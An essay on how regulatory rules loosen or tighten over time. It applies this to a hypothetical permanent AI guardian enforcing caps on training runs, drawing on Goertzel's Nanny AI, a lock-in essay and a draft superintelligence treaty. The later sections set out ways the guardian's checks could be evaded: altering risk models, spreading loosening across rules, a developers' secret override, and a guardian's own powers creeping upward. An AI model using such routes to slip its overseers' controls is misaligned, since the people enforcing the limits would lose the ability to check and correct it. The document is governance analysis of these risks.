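Renewal of temporary measures can become almost automatic. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act relaxed the limits on surveillance, and Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress then made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate failed to agree. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, passed in 1974 to last six months, survived in successive versions until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. NASA's waivers for the shuttle boosters also had to be renewed for each flight.

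The ozone treaty has a better record. Developed countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, except for "critical uses" that had no practical alternative. These exemptions expired, and a government that wanted another had to apply again. A panel of technical experts examined each application, and all the parties to the treaty decided. The American exemption fell from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to about 235 in 2016, its last year. The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used to kill pests in traded goods, but with no expiry date, and world use for that purpose has stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year. Quarantine may have fewer substitutes, so the expiry clause cannot be credited with the whole difference. The main difference from the shuttle's waivers seems to be that people outside the applicant's government decided on each renewal.

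The wording of an expiry rule can also weaken it. The EU's restrictions on hazardous substances in electronics include exemptions that expire, but an exemption stays valid while the European Commission considers an application to renew it. Several exemptions for lead that were due to end in July 2021 were still in force three years later because the Commission had not decided whether to renew them.

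Expiry dates can also weaken protection when they apply to the safeguards themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the announcement of the 47 proposals cited an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to add expiry dates to existing regulations. Under such an order, people who want to keep a safeguard have to win its renewal each time it is due to expire.

### When tightening accumulates

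Tightening can also go too far through a series of reasonable steps. If a hundred safety requirements each add 1% to the cost of a power station, together they multiply it by 2.7. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that this had happened to American reactors. He called it "regulatory ratcheting", after the tool that turns only one way, and blamed it for quadrupling the cost of a plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, on top of inflation. If utilities build coal plants instead, more people die from air pollution, so many sensible safety rules could together make the energy supply less safe.

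The evidence supports only part of this. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues traced over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Cohen's defenders can reply that sites need so much supervision partly because regulations change.

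Since the 1980s, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited its own power to tighten requirements on existing plants. Unless a new requirement is necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules, the Commission may impose it on an existing plant only if it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Unlike the appliance law, American nuclear law therefore tends to make tightening harder than loosening. A company can make minimal increases in risk without the Commission's approval, but the Commission must justify reversing them.

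One-way rules also preserve mistakes, and that risk discourages tightening in the first place. Suppose a stricter standard is equally likely to be right, bringing 4 units of benefit a year for 20 years, or wrong, doing 6 units of harm a year. If regulators can withdraw a wrong standard after two years, trying it is worth 34 units on average (half of 80, minus half of 12). If they can never withdraw it, trying it loses 20 on average (half of 80, minus half of 120), and a sensible regulator leaves the old standard alone. Permit holders reason the same way. *Antibacksliding*, an article on the Clean Water Act, compares a permit to a contract and warns them to examine any limit carefully before agreeing to it.

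Strict procedures can also reduce public support for a rule. International IDEA's *Parliamentary Rules Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design* puts protecting parliamentary rules from the majority first among its recommendations. But it warns that if protections for the opposition stop elected majorities from governing, the resulting frustration strengthens the movements those protections were meant to restrain.

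These objections are strongest where mistakes are recoverable. An overly strict dishwasher standard or cap on AI training runs wastes money every year until somebody corrects it. But if a loosened cap allows a catastrophe, nobody may be able to undo the damage. That favours making the few rules that prevent such disasters hard to loosen, while leaving a way to fix demonstrable errors, as the Clean Water Act's exceptions do.

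### Bulkheads

In *Administrative Bulkheads*, the lawyer Kenta Tsuda proposes a way to decide which decisions deserve the harder procedure. He starts from the poor record of official predictions. One study of 225 American environmental impact statements found that their population forecasts were off by more than 50% on average. Tsuda doubts that more information would fix this. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, critics said regulators should have foreseen a blowout, but he replies that regulators who had studied blowouts might have missed some other danger. So he wants the law to limit how much damage a wrong prediction can do, as a ship's bulkheads confine a leak to one compartment.

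Under Tsuda's rule, an agency would sort an action's possible effects by how far they could spread. It would need only a plausible path from the action to the harm, not a precise probability, and that path could include the agency's own mistakes. If the harm could spread beyond one locality to a regional, national or global natural system, the law would presume it significant, and the agency would have to write a full impact statement unless it could show otherwise. Local actions would face lighter rules, and officials could learn from the ones that failed. Tsuda accepts that agencies would give up some useful projects and that public alarm might exaggerate some risks.

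He based the rule on the environmental review law, which lets an agency go ahead once it has disclosed the danger. The courts and Congress have since weakened that law, so the proposal would now need new legislation. A rule meant to prevent catastrophe would also need to include the power to refuse permission.

Tsuda expects his rule to push agencies away from very large projects and towards many small ones, which he regards as an advantage. But small projects can add up, and a hundred local decisions can damage a river system as thoroughly as one dam. The rule would work best where harm spreads by escaping containment, because a single decision then allows the escape. In the invented treaty, the year 1 exemption kept dangerous systems inside sealed buildings, and the year 9 amendment let them out. Tsuda's test would have given that amendment the heaviest scrutiny of the six, even though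 it left the largest legal run at 2,000 units.

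## Amending the rules of a permanent AI guardian

People decide whether a change to an appliance standard, an ozone limit or a constitution is allowed. The designers of an AI guardian would have to settle much of that in advance, including who may amend its rules and how. Most of the proposals barely cover this.

Goertzel's AI Nanny would be designed with strong inhibitions against altering its own goals and against rapidly increasing its intelligence. He considers the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, and replies only "Oops." If the 200 years ran out before anyone knew how to build a safe successor, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries.

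The Nanny would also avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This clause could loosen the rules without any amendment, a possibility Goertzel doesn't discuss. If people slowly got used to larger training runs until a strong majority objected to stopping one, the Nanny would no longer enforce the limit.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how a dominant power could keep a constitution in force indefinitely. The power would train an AI with at least human-level abilities to enforce the constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of it in several places. It would periodically reload the original copy to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the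 American Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to it.

The essay builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of society locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has become much smaller. A locked-in constitution could still contain a procedure for amending it, and the AI would presumably enforce that procedure too.

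The most detailed amendment rules come from a draft treaty that people, rather than an AI, would enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (basic steps of arithmetic), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body would manage the limits under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

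| Change | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training runs | Technical body | Either Council member, by veto |
| Urgent changes to those limits | Director-general of the technical body | Lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them |
| Exemptions from the ban | Technical body, for activities the director-general considers safe | Either Council member, by veto |
| The articles of the treaty | Executive Council, by consensus | Either Council member |

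Scher and colleagues argue that this protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That seems right as long as one of the two powers wants to keep a limit. If both want to raise it, no other country has a vote, although all of them share the risk. The other countries may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the draft doesn't give the conference power to change anything.

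### Raising a cap by a quarter, twenty times

None of these proposals tests its procedure on a long series of amendments. Suppose a guardian enforces a cap of 100 units on training runs, and runs of 2,000 units are dangerous. The member countries raise the cap by 25% every year for twenty years. Together the increases multiply the cap by 1.25²⁰, or about 87. The 14th increase takes it past the danger level, to 2,274 units.

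Suppose also that, in the guardian's risk model, each unit above 100 adds 0.000005 to the yearly chance of catastrophe, so at 2,000 units the added risk is about 1% a year. The countries could have given the guardian any of four checks.

| Check | Test | First increase refused | Cap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the previous version | No more than 50% above the current cap | None | 8,674 |
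| Against the original | No more than 50% above the first cap | 2nd | 125 |
| Fixed risk budget | All amendments together add no more than 0.002 to the yearly risk | 8th | 477 |
| Whole rulebook, every ten years | No legal run may reach 2,000 units | None | 8,674, until the second review |

The same 50% tolerance allows every increase under the first check but almost none under the second. It is reasonable for a single change but very strict for twenty years of changes, since it would hold the countries to 150 units or less even if they had excellent reasons to go further. If the guardian compared each proposal with the original but had no limit to apply, it would report a larger multiple of the original every year while all twenty increases passed.

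The risk budget allows 400 units above the original cap. Seven increases have used 377 of them, so the eighth, which needs another 119, would exceed the budget. The budget also covers loosenings that don't change the cap. If the countries had already used half of it by replacing monthly inspections with yearly ones, the guardian would refuse the fifth increase, which takes the cap to 305.

The periodic review fails because of its timing. In year 10 the cap is 931, less than half the danger level, and the reviewers approve it. In year 20 they find that it is more than four times the danger level and that dangerous runs have been legal for six years. They can restore the old cap immediately, but they can't undo a system trained in year 15. The review would have worked better if it had required a fivefold safety margin, because the reviewers would have objected in year 10.

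Even a small yearly risk adds up if a guardian is meant to last forever. By the hazard formula, an extra 0.002 a year means about a 10% chance of catastrophe over 50 years and a 63% chance over 500. To keep the total low indefinitely, the permitted yearly risk would have to keep falling, so the rules would have to tighten even if nobody proposed an amendment.

### A cap that loosens without an amendment

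Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. If the countries leave the cap at 100 units and this trend continues, the danger level falls from 2,000 units to 667 after one year, 222 after two and 74 after three, which is below the cap. At that rate, the rule would loosen as much in just over four years as it did through all twenty amendments.

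The checks against the previous version and the original never start, because there is no proposal to review. If somebody ran them anyway, they would find that the cap is still 100. The ten-year review would come seven years too late. The risk budget would catch the change only if someone kept the risk model up to date and the guardian could act without waiting for a proposal.

Better algorithms also undermine monitoring. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, outside its monitored facilities. By its figures, such a cluster would take about two years to train a system using 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for four more years, the same cluster could train an equally capable system in nine days.

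For this reason the draft also bans most research that makes AI training more efficient, and it sets the cap low enough to leave some room for progress. Average rates of progress can mislead, because a single design, the transformer behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Even a fairly successful ban would only slow the loosening. A twentyfold safety margin would last about 16 years if progress continued at 20% a year, and about 61 years at 5%.

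The Council's veto becomes a weakness when algorithms are improving, because leaving the cap unchanged then loosens the rule, and either power could block a lower cap indefinitely. The director-general could lower the cap at once, but only for thirty days unless the Council agreed. Adding members would make the problem worse. If each member has a 30% chance of vetoing a given reduction, a council of two would block it about half the time and a council of five 83% of the time.

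A treaty could instead lower the cap automatically in step with measured progress unless the Council votes to stop it. The draft has no such clause, although its technical body would test new models partly to see whether the limits need revising. But a cap that fell to a third of its level every year would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

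### Ways round a cumulative check

If the risk budget blocks the eighth increase, a country might try to change what the guardian counts against the budget. Suppose it persuades the others that runs below 1,000 units are harmless, and they amend the risk model accordingly but leave the budget unchanged. The first ten increases now use none of the budget, and the guardian does not refuse one until the twelfth, so the cap reaches 1,164 units instead of 477.

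The new model may well be right, so a ban on changing models would be a mistake. The guardian could instead treat the change as an amendment. It would calculate the permitted cap under the old and new models and report the difference, and the countries would have to decide openly whether the evidence justified the change.

Definitions can create similar loopholes. The draft treaty closes one by counting operations in either a standard number format or the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher figure. But further training of a pre-treaty model may use up to 10²³ operations per run, so ten runs in a row could use as much computing as the draft allows for a whole new model, unless the inspectors count them together. The draft also sets no upper limit on the runs that the technical body may exempt.

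Countries could also spread a loosening over several rules. If they raised the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to 64, the cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in six months instead of two years. If they then allowed a forbidden technique that halves the computing needed, the cluster could produce an equally capable system in three months. Checking each rule separately would reveal a fourfold change and a twofold change but miss the eightfold total. To catch this, the guardian needs a single measure for all the rules, such as how quickly somebody could build a dangerous system without inspectors noticing.

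An applicant might ask for increases whose added risk is too small to estimate. Raising the cap 87-fold in 1% steps would take 449 amendments, and the risk model might round the risk of each one to zero. The guardian could deduct at least, say, 0.00001 from the budget for every loosening, so that 200 of them would use it up. The cap would then have reached about 730 units, which is more than the budget was supposed to allow but far less than 8,674. This minimum deduction would penalise some trivial corrections, although applicants could bundle those together.

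A crisis gives countries a reason to start again with a new treaty. Suppose that during a pandemic they allow runs of 1,000 units for a year to help develop vaccines. Afterwards the laboratories have the equipment, no disaster has followed, and a conference adopts a new treaty with an original cap of 1,000. The earlier amendments no longer count against the budget, so it is full again. The draft's thirty-day limit on urgent changes would help if the Council let those changes lapse. A stricter version would let only urgent reductions skip the vote.

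### What an AI enforcer would remember

An AI guardian would be much better than a committee at noticing most of these moves. Committees lose members, files and their sense of what used to be normal. A guardian could keep every version of the rules and the reasons given for each change, and it could recalculate their cumulative effect as carefully for the 449th request as for the first. If engineers reloaded the original copy, as the Forethought essay describes, they could ask it about the whole series of changes at once, whereas a human review body cannot consult its founders after a century.

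Somebody has to choose what the guardian measures, and a perfect memory doesn't help if they choose the wrong thing. A guardian that tracked only the size of training runs would report no change during the four years in which better algorithms made the cap useless. One that tracked the yearly risk of catastrophe would rely on a model that is hard to test, because the catastrophe has never happened. The reloaded original would have only the information its makers had at the launch, so engineers would have to tell it about the new algorithms, and its verdict would depend on what they chose to tell it.

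GreaterWrong's short reference entry *Nanny AI* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a far more powerful AI that reliably does good. If so, Goertzel's guardian loses much of its appeal, since he recommends it as the easier project.

Anyone who can quietly adjust the measure can also amend the rules without a vote. Goertzel accepts that the developers might secretly build in an override that makes the Nanny obey only them. He thinks fear of what suspicious outsiders might do would help deter them, and that an open, international project would make such an override less likely.

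### What its founders got wrong

Even a guardian that worked perfectly, blocking every accumulation of small changes, would keep its founders' judgment in force permanently, including any mistakes. The founders in the example believed that runs of 2,000 units were dangerous. If the true figure is 200,000, the guardian will refuse the eighth increase forever, and people will never get the medicines that larger systems might have found. If the true figure is 200, the guardian will let the cap rise to 477 and report no problem. Correcting either error requires an amendment.

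The founders may also be wrong about what matters. The US Constitution, which Madison and Hamilton would return to interpret, protected slavery, for example. The Forethought essay cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die off, and raises the possibility that moral progress works the same way. A machine that applied one generation's values indefinitely would remove that source of correction.

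A guardian's own powers could also grow by small steps. The essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. It also suggests that a world committed only to a few minimal moral norms might slide into a much more complete lock-in. The draft treaty shows how one restriction can require another. Limits on training do little if algorithms improve, so the draft also restricts research, and it would enforce this through interviews with researchers and checks on their employment. Scher and colleagues concede that such powers could serve authoritarian ends, though they think an unchecked race to superintelligence is more likely to do so. A review that counted only loosenings would miss this kind of growth, so the guardian would also need a running total of its own powers.

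One compromise is for the guardian to stop a series of amendments but leave the final decision to the members. When the eighth increase exceeds the budget, the guardian would refuse it and ask the members whether to go from the original 100 units to 596 and enlarge the budget to match. Splitting a large increase into small ones would then give no advantage, and the members could still correct the founders' estimate.

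But the members could then enlarge the budget a little at a time. If they may do so only once every 25 years, twenty increases take 500 years instead of twenty years, which leaves much more time to discover a mistake, though the members can still make all twenty. Only a guardian that could refuse its members forever would prevent this, and it would also preserve every error in its original rules. For a rule against extinction, slow amendment still seems the better risk, because members can grant a wrongly refused increase later. The argument weakens as refusals last longer, because a later correction doesn't compensate people who lived and died under a mistaken rule.

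How the arrangement ends also matters. Goertzel's Nanny hands over power on a fixed date, whether or not anyone is ready. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions when certain conditions hold, such as several years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Conditions follow the evidence better than a date does, but somebody has to certify that they have been met. Under the draft's amendment rules, the United States and China would probably do this, and they are the two countries with the most to gain from restarting the race.
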